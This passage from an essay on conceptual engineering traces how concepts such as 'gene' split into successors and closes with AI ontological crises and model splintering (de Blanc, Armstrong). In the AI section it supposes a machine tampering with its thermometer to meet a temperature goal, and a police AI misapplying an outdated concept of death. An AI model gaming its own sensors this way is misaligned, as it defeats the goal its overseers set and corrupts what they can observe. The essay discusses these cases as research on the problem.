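The limit applies to the successors as a set and does not necessarily determine which one keeps the word. If a carpenter replaces a pocketknife with a saw and a pair of scissors, we can ask whether the new tools do everything the knife did, but it would be pointless to ask which of them is now the knife. Nado also allows that competing concepts may serve a purpose equally well.

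Radical functionalism thus gives less support to the normative reading of the purpose rule than it might seem to, because the question of which concepts people need is separate from how they should distribute the available words among them. For example, Fajans's proposal to call isotopes separate elements and group them into pleiads would have given chemists a concept for each of their purposes. It arguably passes Nado's test, even though the successor more useful to chemists would have lost the word "element". The best argument against it was Aston's appeal to continuity. Keeping old texts readable is a purpose too, but a word serves it by keeping roughly its old use.

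### Do concepts have purposes?

Cappelen doubts that functionalists can say what the purpose of a concept is. *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem* (Queloz 2022) presents this doubt as a dilemma. We can always say that the purpose of the concept of a tiger is to let us think and talk about tigers, but this doesn't help us decide whether a revised concept still serves that purpose. If we look for a more informative purpose, we find that people do countless things with a single concept, which vary between conversations, and picking one seems arbitrary.

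Nado replies that people use concepts for their own purposes, even if the concepts themselves have none. A hammer is for driving nails, but someone who regularly uses it as a paperweight may reasonably complain about a new model that rolls off the desk. A functionalist can count every such use as a purpose without a general theory of what purposes are. This answers the doubt about whether purposes exist, but it makes the charge of arbitrariness harder to answer, because a functionalist who counts every use still has to decide which ones a revision must preserve.

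Jorem calls this the selection problem. Some uses of a concept are insignificant. Before 2006, for example, people used "planet" to classify nine objects in the solar system, and nobody thinks a new definition had to preserve that use. Other uses are harmful. When the law did not count forced sex within marriage as rape, the concept of rape protected some offenders from punishment, and the point of changing it was to end that protection. Jorem tests whether any of four technical notions of a function excludes the uses we should not preserve.

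- A contextually stable function is something that people do with a concept every time they use it. Edward Craig proposed that we use the concept of knowledge to identify good sources of information, but a person who remarks that knowledge is valuable isn't identifying a source. Anything that people do with a concept on every occasion, such as sorting things into categories, is probably too general to limit revision.
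- A designed function is what the creators of a concept intended it to do. Probably nobody designed the concept of knowledge, and if somebody did, we don't know why. Designers can also have bad intentions.
- A proper function is an effect that explains why a concept has survived, as pumping blood explains why animals have hearts. Classifying nine objects is not a proper function of "planet", because the concept is much older than the discovery of Pluto. But protecting husbands from punishment may well have helped to keep the narrow concept of rape in use.
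- A system function is a contribution to what some larger system can do, like one worker's task on an assembly line. It is hard to say what system the concept of marriage belongs to or what it contributes. Legal and religious systems can also oppress people, and a concept may contribute to that.

Jorem concludes that no definition of "function" will determine which purposes are worth serving, so we have to judge that case by case. Functionalism still has some content, because once we identify a worthwhile purpose, we can ask how well a proposed concept serves it.

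The example of rape supports this conclusion better than the example of Pluto. Nobody used "planet" in order to have a class with nine members. The number resulted from applying the concept, so it was never a purpose if a purpose is something people want to achieve. But some people did want the law to protect husbands, and we cannot exclude that purpose by definition as easily. Harmful purposes don't matter to the normative reading of the purpose rule, which concerns which successor should get the word, but anyone predicting which one will get it has to consider them, because people with bad purposes influence usage too.

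### Why users should accept a new concept

Queloz approaches the selection problem by asking why the users of a proposed concept should let it guide their thinking. An engineer may answer that the new concept is more precise or more consistent than the old one. Queloz thinks this is often not enough. In an analogy he borrows from Ludwig Wittgenstein, a person who wants to cut bread won't thank you for a razor blade just because it is sharper than a bread knife. If a philosopher makes the concept of a person precise, and the precise version permits killing infants in some situations, people who find this abhorrent can reasonably prefer the vague concept.

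Queloz's best example is a debate about liberty. Ronald Dworkin wanted to define liberty so that it could not conflict with equality. Bernard Williams objected that the concept of liberty comes from a basic concern not to be in someone else's power, and that redefining liberty does not change this concern. Satisfying it will sometimes mean having less equality, however people define the words. If Williams is right, a consistent pair of concepts would hide a real conflict from people, who are better off with the inconsistent ones.

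Queloz accepts that theorists in logic and formal semantics could have good reason to adopt Scharp's two concepts of truth there, because they already want consistency above almost anything else. But Scharp has come to believe that most philosophical concepts, including freedom and justice, are inconsistent, and wants to improve them in a similar spirit. Queloz doubts that consistency always matters most outside theoretical work. The example of liberty supports his doubt, although it doesn't show that the inconsistency in every such concept reflects a real conflict between things people care about.

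His own proposal is that a concept's purpose depends on its users' present concerns, as long as they would still endorse those concerns after critical reflection. A concept has a purpose if using it tends, in favourable circumstances, to help satisfy such a concern. Unlike an appeal to proper functions, this works even for a concept that nobody has used yet. It also gives users a reason to adopt the concept, since it will help them get something they already want.

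Köhler and Veluwenkamp (2024), in *Conceptual Engineering*, object that people's concerns may be bad, and that reflection won't always correct them. They imagine a community whose concept of marriage excludes same-sex couples. There are decisive reasons to change the concept, but some members have no concern that the change would serve, even on reflection. Köhler and Veluwenkamp don't see why this should count against the change. They propose that conceptual engineers work towards a concept's "normative function", meaning an effect that gives people good reason to have the concept, whether or not they recognise the reason. The reason may be moral, or it may concern knowledge or a person's own well-being.

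Queloz worries that reformers who cannot offer people a reason they would accept will have to manipulate or coerce them. Köhler and Veluwenkamp reply that a government, similarly, need not give every taxpayer a reason they accept for each tax, provided it can justify the procedure for deciding on taxes. They admit that it is better to persuade people when we can. The comparison is only partly convincing, because no community has a body with the authority to decide which concepts everyone must use, and the votes on "planet" and "element" bound only the people who chose to follow them.

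Normative functions solve the problem of harmful purposes, since protecting rapists gives nobody a good reason to have a concept. But we have to know what matters before we can say what a concept's purpose is, so people who disagree about marriage will disagree about its normative function too. The account may also count reasons that seem irrelevant. Scharp imagines someone who thinks abortion is permissible and infanticide is not, but finds these views hard to reconcile with a certain theory of how things persist through time. This person might adopt a different concept of time to remove the difficulty. Scharp is uneasy about this because the reason has nothing to do with whether the new concept is a good concept of time. Köhler and Veluwenkamp expect some reasons to be of the wrong kind, but they do not say which.

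They also accept that a concept may have several equally important normative functions. In that case, they think it may be best to have several versions of the concept, or a single version that serves all these functions equally well. So even if functionalists count only the purposes that matter, those purposes may not determine a single successor.

Marchiori (2025), in *Conceptual affordances*, offers a way to choose between concepts that all serve their purposes adequately. The idea comes from psychology and design, where an affordance is something an object lets a particular user do in a particular setting. A chair lets people sit, but it also lets them stand on it to reach a shelf. Marchiori argues that concepts have affordances too, including ones that nobody intended. In a clinic, the concept of a disorder lets people draw conclusions about diagnosis and treatment, while elsewhere it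 may lead them to avoid or exclude people with the disorder. If two concepts would serve doctors equally well, we could prefer the one less likely to lead to stigma.

This advice is sensible, but it faces a larger version of Jorem's selection problem, since a concept has more possible uses than actual ones and someone has to decide which of them matter. The advice may be more useful for choosing words, since a word can mislead readers, as "fish" did in California's law, even when the concept behind it serves its purpose.

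### Identity by origin

The philosophers Mark Sainsbury and Michael Tye reject a premise of moderate functionalism. On their view, called originalism, a concept's identity depends on its origin, not on its content or purpose. A concept begins when somebody introduces it, and it continues as later thinkers take it over from earlier ones. In the twelfth century "meat" applied to anything edible, and now it applies to flesh. Sainsbury and Tye hold that the concept has stayed the same while its content has changed.

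"Jade" shows how this differs from Prinzing's view. When Europeans transferred the word from an American kidney remedy to Chinese carvings, both its extension and its purpose changed, so Prinzing would presumably have to say that they replaced their concept. An originalist would say that they kept the same concept, provided that later speakers meant to keep using the one they had inherited.

Originalism also settles how many concepts a split involves, because it holds that every concept has exactly one origin and that no two concepts share one. Sainsbury and Tye therefore count Newton's undivided concept of mass and its two successors as three concepts. Truth, ascending truth and descending truth would be three concepts for the same reason. Originalists thus agree with Nado that neither successor is the old concept, but originalism doesn't explain why ascending and descending truth make better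 replacements for truth than any other two new concepts would. To explain that, an originalist still has to appeal to purpose or content.

Identity by origin doesn't tell us who should have the word either. In an example from Sainsbury and Tye, Italian map-makers read Marco Polo's notes and cannot tell whether "Madagascar" is an island or a city on the African coast. In one version, they decide that he must have meant the island, and label it accordingly. In the other, they give up on working out what he meant and name the island "Madagascar" themselves. According to originalism, the map-makers keep Polo's concept in the first version and create a new one in the second. They draw the same map in both, so a sailor who uses it to find the island has no reason to care which concept they had.

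## Gene: what happens when a concept serves several purposes

The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen coined "gene" in 1909, and biologists have passed the word on ever since, so an originalist could say that they have had a single concept all along. Over that time, they have changed both how they define a gene and what they want the concept for. Two biologists who agree about every letter of a stretch of DNA may now disagree about how many genes it contains. Chemists wanted much the same thing from "element" before and after they learned about isotopes, so it made sense to ask which successor served that purpose better. What biologists want from "gene", however, has changed over the decades and still varies between laboratories.

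### From predicting to explaining

In the first few decades of the twentieth century, classical geneticists used the concept to predict patterns of inheritance, and these predictions didn't depend on what genes are made of. For example, a pea plant carries two copies of a gene for height, one from each parent, and one copy of the tall version is enough to make the plant tall. If a breeder crosses two plants that each carry one tall and one short version, about a quarter of the offspring should inherit two short versions and be short.

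Geneticists also found that some genes usually pass to offspring together because they lie on the same chromosome. Paired chromosomes exchange segments, which geneticists call recombination, and this separates distant genes more often than close ones. Geneticists could work out the order of genes along a chromosome by counting how often recombination separated them. They disagreed about what genes physically were, and most of their guesses were wrong. They also didn't know how a gene produces its effects. To them, a fruit fly's gene for white eyes was whatever made the difference between a white-eyed fly and an otherwise identical red-eyed fly.

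In 1941 George Beadle and Edward Tatum suggested that each gene's main function is to produce one enzyme, because single-gene mutations in bread mould seemed to leave it without a working enzyme. After James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA in 1953, biologists could think of genes as sequences of chemical letters. Classical geneticists had often assumed that a gene was at once the unit that mutates, the unit that recombination moves and the unit that has its own effect on the organism. Seymour Benzer's work on viruses in the 1950s showed that these units differ in size. A mutation can change a single letter, and recombination can cut through the middle of a gene. Benzer named the three units the muton, the recon and the cistron.

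This was itself a split, and the word "gene" went to the cistron, the unit that has an effect. All three units matter for predicting inheritance, so the classical purpose gave no obvious reason to prefer one. But by then many geneticists were more interested in what genes do inside cells. By the 1970s most molecular biologists took a gene to be a continuous stretch of DNA that a cell copies into RNA, whose sequence determines the order of the amino acids in one protein. They used this molecular concept to explain how cells make their products.

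The classical concept of the gene survived alongside the molecular one. Population geneticists, who study how versions of genes become more or less common, still use it, and the two concepts do not always refer to the same DNA. Most people of northern European descent can digest milk as adults, and they inherit this ability as if it depended on one dominant gene. The DNA difference responsible lies next to the gene for lactase, the enzyme that breaks down milk sugar, inside a gene for an unrelated protein. It affects whether adult cells keep making lactase. A classical geneticist would therefore call this piece of DNA the gene for digesting milk, while a molecular biologist would say that it only regulates the lactase gene.

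### Counting genes

Under the molecular definition, each gene makes one product. In the late 1970s, however, biologists discovered that the genes of animals and plants usually contain interruptions. The cell copies the whole stretch into RNA, cuts out some segments (introns) and joins the rest (exons). It can also join different combinations of exons, which biologists call alternative splicing. One human gene, for example, has six exons. Thyroid cells join the first four and use them to make calcitonin, a hormone that lowers blood calcium. Nerve cells leave out the fourth, join the other five and make a different molecule, which widens blood vessels. We could call this one gene with two products, or two genes that share some of their DNA.

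A region of human chromosome 9 codes for two proteins that help prevent tumours. Each protein has its own first exon and its own promoter, the nearby sequence where copying starts, but they share the second exon. Cells read RNA in groups of three letters, and for these two proteins the groups begin at different letters, as THE CAT ATE becomes HEC ATA TE if a reader starts one letter late. The shared exon therefore gives two unrelated amino acid sequences. Databases list the region as one gene, CDKN2A, but a geneticist who thinks every gene has its own promoter would count two.

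The opposite also happens in trans-splicing, where a cell joins pieces of RNA copied from separate stretches of DNA, sometimes on different chromosomes. A single gene may then be scattered across the genome, or several genes may together make one protein. Brigandt, in *The epistemic goal of a concept*, describes various rules biologists apply to such cases. Under some, a gene can have several products, but the stretches involved in trans-splicing count as separate genes. Under others, those stretches count as one gene. The choice often depends on what a biologist is studying. Someone who studies RNA can count genes fairly simply, because each stretch that a cell copies as a unit gives one initial RNA. Counting is harder for someone who studies proteins, because one stretch may correspond to many products and one product to many stretches.

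No single structure is found in everything biologists call a gene and in nothing else. Biologists use different rules to decide what counts as a gene, but the resulting categories overlap a great deal, so they mostly agree about ordinary cases. Unlike "jade", which covers two chemically distinct kinds of stone, the molecular concept of a gene covers an open-ended set of categories, and the same biologist may use different ones at different times.

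### What a concept is for

Brigandt's account of such changes has become one of the main attempts to connect a scientific term's meaning with its purpose. In this account, a scientific concept has three components: its reference, its inferential role and its epistemic goal. The inferential role consists of the inferences and explanations the concept currently supports. It includes the definition and other knowledge that scientists need to find and study what the concept refers to. The epistemic goal is what scientists want the concept to help them infer, explain or discover, whether or not it can do so yet.

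| | Classical gene, 1930s | Molecular gene, 1970s | Molecular gene today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Whatever makes an inherited difference to a trait | Continuous stretches of DNA, each with one product | Varies with the context |
| Inferential role | Rules of inheritance, positions on chromosomes | How DNA determines RNA and protein | The same, with splicing and other complications |
| Epistemic goal | Predict patterns of inheritance | Explain how genes make their products | Explain how genes make their products |

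A change in the inferential role is rational if the new role meets the epistemic goal better than the old one. A change of reference is rational if it results from such a change in role. Molecular biologists have had the same goal since the 1970s, so they were right to give up the definition of a gene as a continuous stretch with one product once they knew about splicing. The discoveries that justified this were about how DNA produces RNA and protein, which the concept was meant to explain. New beliefs alone would not have been enough, because scientists learn new things about genes every day without redefining them.

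With this more careful version of the purpose rule, we can ask whether the change served the goal, rather than which successor is the real old concept. Brigandt does not think it matters much whether we count the result as the same concept or a new one, since we can describe exactly what changed either way.

In *The Dynamics of Scientific Concepts*, a later work, Brigandt stresses the difference between how scientists use a term and what they use it for. Biologists, for example, apply the concept of an evolutionary novelty to structures such as feathers and the vertebrate jaw, which no ancestor of the group had. But they disagree about how to define a novelty, because every new structure has precursors and there may be no sharp line between a new structure and a modified old one. Brigandt argues that the concept's main purpose is to identify a problem, the origin of new structures, which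 biologists can solve only by combining evidence from fossils, embryos and genes. A vague concept can serve this purpose well, though it would be a poor one for classifying structures. A successor with a sharper definition would look better on most tests, but it might be worse if it led biologists to argue about the boundary instead of explaining how new structures arose.

Biologists' shared goal of explaining how DNA produces RNA and protein can account for why they gave up the old definition of the gene, and perhaps why they still understand each other. But the goal is too broad to determine which new definition should replace the old one, because every current definition contributes to it. Brigandt accepts this limitation. Biologists spell out the goal in different ways, and each version justifies a different way of counting genes.

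### When the goal itself changes

The earlier change from the classical to the molecular concept is harder to justify because the goal changed too. The molecular concept better explains how cells make proteins, but that would not justify it to a geneticist of 1930, who used the concept for a different purpose. Brigandt divides the change into small steps and judges each one by the goal scientists had just before it. Classical geneticists wanted to predict inheritance, and understanding the effect of each gene was part of that, so discoveries about enzymes in the 1940s improved the concept by the geneticists' own standard. As these discoveries accumulated, geneticists came to care mainly about the effects of genes and less about patterns of inheritance. They could then judge the discoveries of the 1960s by the newer goal.

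The method avoids judging scientists by goals they did not yet have. But a series of sensible steps can lead to a result nobody would have chosen at the start. A farmer may put a workbench in a barn to repair tools used to look after the cows, find the workshop more useful every year, and finally move the cows out to make room for a lathe. Each change improves the barn by the farmer's standards at the time, but the farmer ends up with nowhere to keep the cows.

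For this reason, the change of goal needs its own justification. Brigandt argues that classical geneticists had already explained patterns of inheritance adequately, and that biologists needed to understand the molecular effects of genes to explain cells and development. This is convincing, but it appeals to what biology as a whole needed, not to the goal of the old concept. Geneticists also kept the classical concept for the purposes it served well. If the molecular concept had made it impossible to talk about inherited differences between organisms, the same steps would look much less like progress.

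So the original purpose did not decide which successor would get the word. In 1930, a geneticist using the purpose rule would have expected "gene" to stay with the concept most useful for predicting inheritance. The word went mostly to a concept with another purpose, and the classical concept kept a smaller share of its use.

### Asking biologists

In *How Biologists Conceptualize Genes*, Stotz, Griffiths and Knight (2004) gave a questionnaire to biological scientists at the University of Sydney to test the claim that researchers in different fields think of genes differently. Philosophers usually learn how scientists use a word by reading what they publish. One distinction that interested Stotz and her colleagues was the philosopher Lenny Moss's contrast between "Gene-P", which people identify by its effect on a trait, and "Gene-D", which they identify by its DNA sequence. People who speak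 of the gene for blue eyes usually mean a Gene-P.

Stotz and colleagues say the answers tentatively support some of their hypotheses about differences between fields. The evidence is modest and comes from a single university. But the results could have contradicted the hypotheses, since biologists in every field might have given the same answers.

A second survey asked about particular molecular cases. Specific cases are a good test because people often give a textbook definition when asked what a gene is, then ignore it in their work. Stotz, Bostanci and Griffiths (2004), in *Tracking the Shift to 'Postgenomics'*, present some of the survey's examples, which involve the complicated ways cells regulate and use DNA. They use these to argue that genes are things cells put together while expressing the genome, not fixed units that exist before a cell reads them. Stotz and Griffiths, in *Genes*,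 explain that the two surveys were meant to map how the concept varies and find out why, not to discover the correct definition.

Their own explanation, in *Experimental philosophy of science* (2008), is that concepts adapt to "epistemic niches", somewhat as species adapt to habitats. A population geneticist and a protein chemist need different things from "gene", so each field ends up with a version that suits its work. We would expect differences between fields if this were true, but the differences do not prove it, because students also pick up their teachers' habits, and a field may keep a version that suits it no better than another would. Novick's warning against assuming that a concept arose because of its present benefits also applies here.

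Griffiths and Stotz, in *Genes in the Postgenomic Era*, distinguish three concepts of the gene. The instrumental gene, which descends from the classical gene, is the one researchers use to relate differences in DNA to differences in organisms. The nominal gene is whatever sequence biologists have agreed to give a gene's name in a database. The postgenomic gene is the set of DNA segments that a cell draws on to make a particular product, wherever they are. The three overlap only partly. *Syntax based gene concepts* (2010) disputes the view, which it attributes to Griffiths and Stotz, that postgenomic concepts will soon replace the nominal gene. It predicts that biologists will keep using computer programs that find likely genes by searching for the short sequences that copying and translation usually require.

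So far that expectation has held up. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *What's in a Gene?* (2026), the computational biologist Steven Salzberg says that gene catalogues still vary a lot because scientists use different tools, and he calls for more research on automated methods. Biologists evidently still want a list of named sequences, even though they know it hides many complications. With a shared list, a doctor and a biochemist can be sure they mean the same stretch of DNA without agreeing on what makes it a gene.

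### Pocketknives and microtomes

In his reply to Strawson, Carnap compared ordinary language to a pocketknife, which is crude but useful for a hundred different purposes. For particular tasks we do better with a special tool, such as a chisel or a microtome, which cuts tissue thin enough for a microscope. When the knife is too crude, we can learn to use it more skilfully, replace it for that one task or invent something new.

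The comparison suggests that people can add specialised concepts without throwing away the old one. Nado, who thinks that theorists may divide a concept's purposes among several successors, goes further and suspects that a concept with many purposes is likely to serve none of them very well. But the comparison leaves out the risk of misunderstanding. Two people in a laboratory may misunderstand each other if they use the word "gene" for different concepts, which wouldn't happen if they only used different knives.

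In *The distinction between generic and specific concepts and why it matters*, Van de Poel (2025) defends concepts that serve several purposes. A generic concept, such as control, freedom or death, serves different purposes in many contexts, while a specific concept serves a well-defined purpose in a particular context. For instance, engineers use the concept of closed-loop control for systems that adjust themselves in response to their own output, as a thermostat does, and political theorists have a separate concept of democratic control. The difference between generic and specific concepts is a matter of degree. Someone who wants to improve a specific concept can check whether the new version serves its purpose better, but generic concepts have too many purposes to provide a clear standard.

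Van de Poel also thinks we cannot do without generic concepts. People can apply them to new situations before anyone has invented a more specific concept, and can use them to develop one. Generic concepts also connect practices that would otherwise seem unrelated, and they support inferences to other general concepts, for example from control to responsibility. "Gene" fits this description fairly well. Biologists have "exon", "cistron" and "transcription unit" for precise work, but a student who learned only these words would struggle to see what breeders, doctors and biochemists have in common.

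One of van de Poel's examples is brain death. From the 1950s, ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had stopped working, and doctors did not know whether to regard such patients as alive. A Harvard committee proposed a specific concept for patients in irreversible coma, which helped doctors decide when to stop treatment and when they could remove organs for transplant. According to van de Poel, the committee succeeded because it did not try to redefine death in general. This is only partly right, because many countries now treat a brain-dead patient as legally dead, so the specific concept has changed what relatives have to accept when a doctor tells them someone has died. Van de Poel regards any such change as an unintended consequence, but reformers who introduce a specific concept should probably expect it to spread.

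### Why concepts fragment

Taylor and Vickers (2016), in *Conceptual fragmentation and the rise of eliminativism*, argue that what happened to "gene" is becoming normal. They say a concept fragments when people discover that a term they thought had one meaning has several, none of which is privileged, and adopt different definitions for different theoretical uses. They list ten fairly clear examples, including species, memory, intelligence and health, and ten more controversial ones. In a typical case, chemists once argued about what an acid really is. Now some define it as a substance that releases hydrogen ions in water, others as one that gives up a proton, and others as one that accepts a pair of electrons.

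Taylor and Vickers describe a three-step process that is enough to fragment a concept, though concepts can fragment in other ways. Researchers first look for a definition that fits every case, but keep finding counterexamples. Taylor and Vickers think this is inevitable because few if any concepts have exact definitions. Even defining "bachelor" as "unmarried man" seems to make the Pope a bachelor. Researchers then start to judge definitions by their usefulness instead. Finally, they find that several definitions are useful. This happens because researchers usually adopt a field's vocabulary early, when they have noticed only a small part of what they will later have to explain. They then find new phenomena that are similar enough to the old ones to be given the same name, but different enough to need another definition.

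The last step describes "gene" well, although the counterexamples came from laboratories rather than philosophers' imaginations. The argument is weaker as a general prediction, because a list of twenty concepts that have fragmented doesn't show what proportion of concepts do. Chemists once had competing definitions of "element", then settled on one that has lasted for a century. Physicists have moved from two uses of "mass" towards one. Both fields grew enormously, but chemists used "isotope" and physicists used "energy" for what the main concept left out.

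Taylor and Vickers offer two tests for when to drop a word. Other things being equal, the case for dropping it is stronger

- the more theoretical roles the word has, because it is then more likely to have slightly different meanings in each, and
- the more heavily an argument depends on what the word means. They mention "Is Pluto a planet?" as a question that depends on this entirely.

The tests apply to a word in a particular debate, so a word may fail in one debate and be harmless in another. "Gene" does badly on both tests in the question "How many genes do humans have?", which a biologist can answer better by giving separate figures for stretches of DNA that code for proteins and stretches that make only RNA. A doctor who tells parents that their child has inherited a faulty gene has no reason to avoid the word. Taylor and Vickers use "concept" freely in their paper, even though they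 think it has fragmented, because their argument doesn't depend on its exact meaning.

Readers have firm views about what a familiar word means, and a writer's definition does not necessarily change them. Taylor and Vickers use a dispute in the philosophy of physics to answer the objection that writers need only say what they mean by a word. Mathias Frisch argued that classical electrodynamics, the theory of charged particles and their fields, is inconsistent, and he carefully explained how he was using the word "theory". Gordon Belot and others still disagreed with him. Vickers later concluded that the two sides had very similar ideas of what the theory contains, and that the small difference determined whether it was consistent.

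Taylor and Vickers also claim that dropping a word unnecessarily does little harm. Brigandt's defence of "gene" is a good reply. More precise terms often apply only to one kind of experiment, so biologists who used only these terms would find it harder to state general results or talk to colleagues in other fields. The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because Taylor and Vickers do not want to ban words everywhere. But some people can't drop a word even when both tests recommend it. A judge applying a law about fish must decide what "fish" means there, and only the legislature can choose another word.

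### What to do with the word

A community whose concept serves several purposes can begin by trying to rank them. Belleri's *On Pluralism and Conceptual Engineering* distinguishes three views of how the purposes relate. On a hierarchical view, some purposes always come first. On an equal-level view, all of them have the same standing. On the third view, which Belleri calls "silent", the purposes cannot be compared, even as equals. On the last two views, people have to choose among the purposes according to what they need in a particular context.

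The philosopher Mona Simion holds a hierarchical view, on which no revision of a concept counts as an improvement if it leaves people knowing less. Suppose hunters endanger roe deer, and lawmakers protect the animals by redefining "deer" to exclude them. The new definition serves a good cause, but "Roe deer are deer" would become false, and Simion concludes that people would lose knowledge. More accurately, they would lose a convenient way of expressing it, since they could still say that roe deer are closely related to red deer. Simion's example does show that ranking purposes is sometimes unnecessary, because lawmakers could protect roe deer by forbidding people to shoot them.

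Another option is to divide the purposes among new concepts. Brigandt and the philosopher Esther Rosario recommend this for gender, with one concept for explaining discrimination, another for deciding legal rights and social recognition, and a third for helping people to find their gender identity empowering. One definition then doesn't have to serve every purpose, but Belleri points out that this raises the question of how the new concepts are related. They may describe different aspects of one thing, be rival descriptions of it, or describe different things. If they describe different things, it is not clear why all three should be concepts of gender. The question is easier to answer for the concepts of a gene, because their histories are connected and they apply to much of the same DNA.

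After the purposes are divided, the old word can be kept, marked or retired. Biologists have mostly kept "gene" as an umbrella term and relied on context or a more exact word when the difference matters. Chemists often mark the senses, so that a substance is a "Brønsted acid" or a "Lewis acid". Marking takes little effort and works well among specialists, but a marked term can mislead other people, as "dwarf planet" misleads readers who expect it to mean a kind of planet. Retiring the word removes the ambiguity, and in a narrow context little may be lost. Engineers comparing materials can say that one resists scratches or dents instead of calling it "hard", though few people would want to give up the word when shopping for a mattress.

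A small illustration with invented numbers shows how these choices depend on the importance of each purpose. Suppose an old concept served purposes A and B, and its two successors, X and Y, serve them to different degrees on a scale from 0 to 1. X scores 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B, while Y scores 0.3 for A and 0.8 for B. If *w* is the share of the total importance that belongs to A, the overall scores are

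X: 0.9*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*) = 0.2 + 0.7*w*

Y: 0.3*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*) = 0.8 − 0.5*w*

X scores higher when 1.2*w* exceeds 0.6, that is, when A has more than half the weight. The last column of the table gives the score if people keep both successors and use each for the purpose it serves better.

| Weight of A | X alone | Y alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
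| 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.87 |

Keeping both concepts scores higher than keeping either alone at every weight in the table, not counting the effort of learning two concepts and the risk of confusing them. The advantage is greatest, at 0.3, when the purposes are equally important. If A had nine tenths of the weight, the advantage would shrink to 0.06, and a community might reasonably decide against a second concept. But even when people should obviously keep both, the scores don't determine which one should have the old word.

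Knowing which purpose matters more may not be enough to choose between X and Y. Suppose Y served A a little better, at 0.5 instead of 0.3. X would then win only if A had more than 0.6 of the weight. If A had 0.55, it would still be the more important purpose, but Y would score 0.635 and X only 0.585, although X serves A much better. A hierarchical view could avoid this by giving A absolute priority, but then even a tiny gain for A would justify any loss for B. On the silent view, there are no weights to calculate with.

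We can't tell how to weight a concept's old purposes from a list of them. The list leaves out how much people would have given up on one purpose to do better on another, which they never had to find out while one concept served both. How often they used the concept for each purpose isn't a reliable measure either, because people often do unimportant things. A geneticist of 1930 and a molecular biologist of 1970 could have agreed that genes help to predict inheritance and to explain what happens in cells, but weighted the two purposes very differently. "Gene" came to refer mainly to the molecular concept as more biologists gave more weight to explaining what happens in cells.

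## Model splintering: an AI's goal when its concepts divide

Biologists who disagree about how to count genes can go on using the word for decades, because their work rarely requires them to settle the question. An AI system that pursues a goal may be less able to postpone such a question. Its programmers state the goal using the concepts of one description of the world. If the system later switches to a finer description, one of those concepts may have several successors, and what the system does next depends on which one the goal now refers to.

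An agent is any person or program that acts to achieve a goal. Researchers often represent that goal as a utility function, which gives every possible state of the world a number, higher for better states. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) points out that the function covers only the states in the agent's ontology, the model it uses to predict what will happen. When the agent replaces its model, the new states have no numbers, and the agent cannot plan until they do. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

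De Blanc gives the example of a machine that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms, as in classical physics. If the machine then adopts a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the model may not include them at all. Defining the goal in terms of the machine's own inputs would avoid this problem, because the inputs stay the same whatever model it uses. De Blanc rejects this because people care about the region itself. A machine whose goal is a certain thermometer reading might tamper with the thermometer.

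### De Blanc's corridor

De Blanc proposes translating the old utility function, U, into the new model. He looks for a map φ that assigns each new state to an old one. The new utility function is then U∘φ, which gives each new state the utility U gave the corresponding old state. The map can also divide a new state between several old ones, in which case the new state gets a weighted average of their utilities.

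To find φ, he also looks for a map φ⁻¹ from old states to new ones, which need not be an exact inverse. Each model should be able to stand in for the other. For example, the agent could predict the result of moving left by translating its current state into the old model, making the prediction there and translating the answer back. If the maps are good, the result should be close to the new model's direct prediction.

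For each possible action *x*, let T*ˣ* be the table of probabilities of getting from one state to another, and let A be the table of probabilities of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new. De Blanc chooses the maps that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ*ₓ* D(T₁*ˣ* ‖ φ⁻¹T₀*ˣ*φ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ*ₓ* D(T₀*ˣ* ‖ φT₁*ˣ*φ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the second table approximates the first and is zero if they match. (The formula in the paper has an extra map in front of A₀ and A₁, which makes the tables the wrong sizes to multiply. This version follows de Blanc's explanation in words.)

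He tried the method on an agent in a corridor that it takes to be four squares long. The agent can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them step by step. The best result of ten runs divided the new squares among the old ones as follows:

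| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new right-hand square gets a utility of 1 and the others get 0, so the agent should still go to the right end. Most people would expect this, although de Blanc allows that someone might, at a stretch, prefer the square next to the end, because the corridor is longer than the agent thought.

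The goal is easy to translate because the agent can detect when it has reached the end. Suppose the goal had instead been to stand on the old third square. The same map gives the new fourth square a utility of 1 and the new middle square about 0.5, so the agent would go to the fourth. That is right if the programmers chose the third square because it was one step from the right end, perhaps to guard a door there. If they chose it because there is a charging point two steps from the left end, the agent should go to the middle square.

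De Blanc's method can't distinguish these cases because it divides the old value among the successors according to how the states of the two models correspond, without using any information about what the goal was for. He could reply that a model including the charging point would give a different map. But then the programmers would have had to put their reasons into the model before they knew which ones would matter.

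De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and does not claim that it solves the problem. It works only for models with a limited number of states, and it would take too much computation for large ones. He suggests finding out how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

### Armstrong's models

Stuart Armstrong, formerly a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, works on a more general problem that he calls model splintering. A model splinters when features that occurred together in it can occur separately in a new model. In the slides for a talk, *"Generalised" models*, he describes ontological crises as the splintering of models of physics, and he thinks moral concepts splinter in much the same way. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, gives the example of death. A police AI built on the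 old definition, by which people die when their hearts stop, would arrest heart transplant surgeons. In the primer, concept extrapolation means extending a concept past such a splintering while preserving as much of its meaning as possible.

Armstrong defines a model as M = (F, E, Q), where

- F is a set of features, each with a name and a range of possible values,
- E is a set of environments, meaning the combinations of values for which the model is supposed to hold, and
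- Q is a probability distribution, which says what some features tell us about others.

In a simple model of a gas, the features are pressure, volume, temperature and the amount of gas. The environments are ordinary temperatures and pressures, and Q is the ideal gas law, which lets us calculate any feature from the other three.

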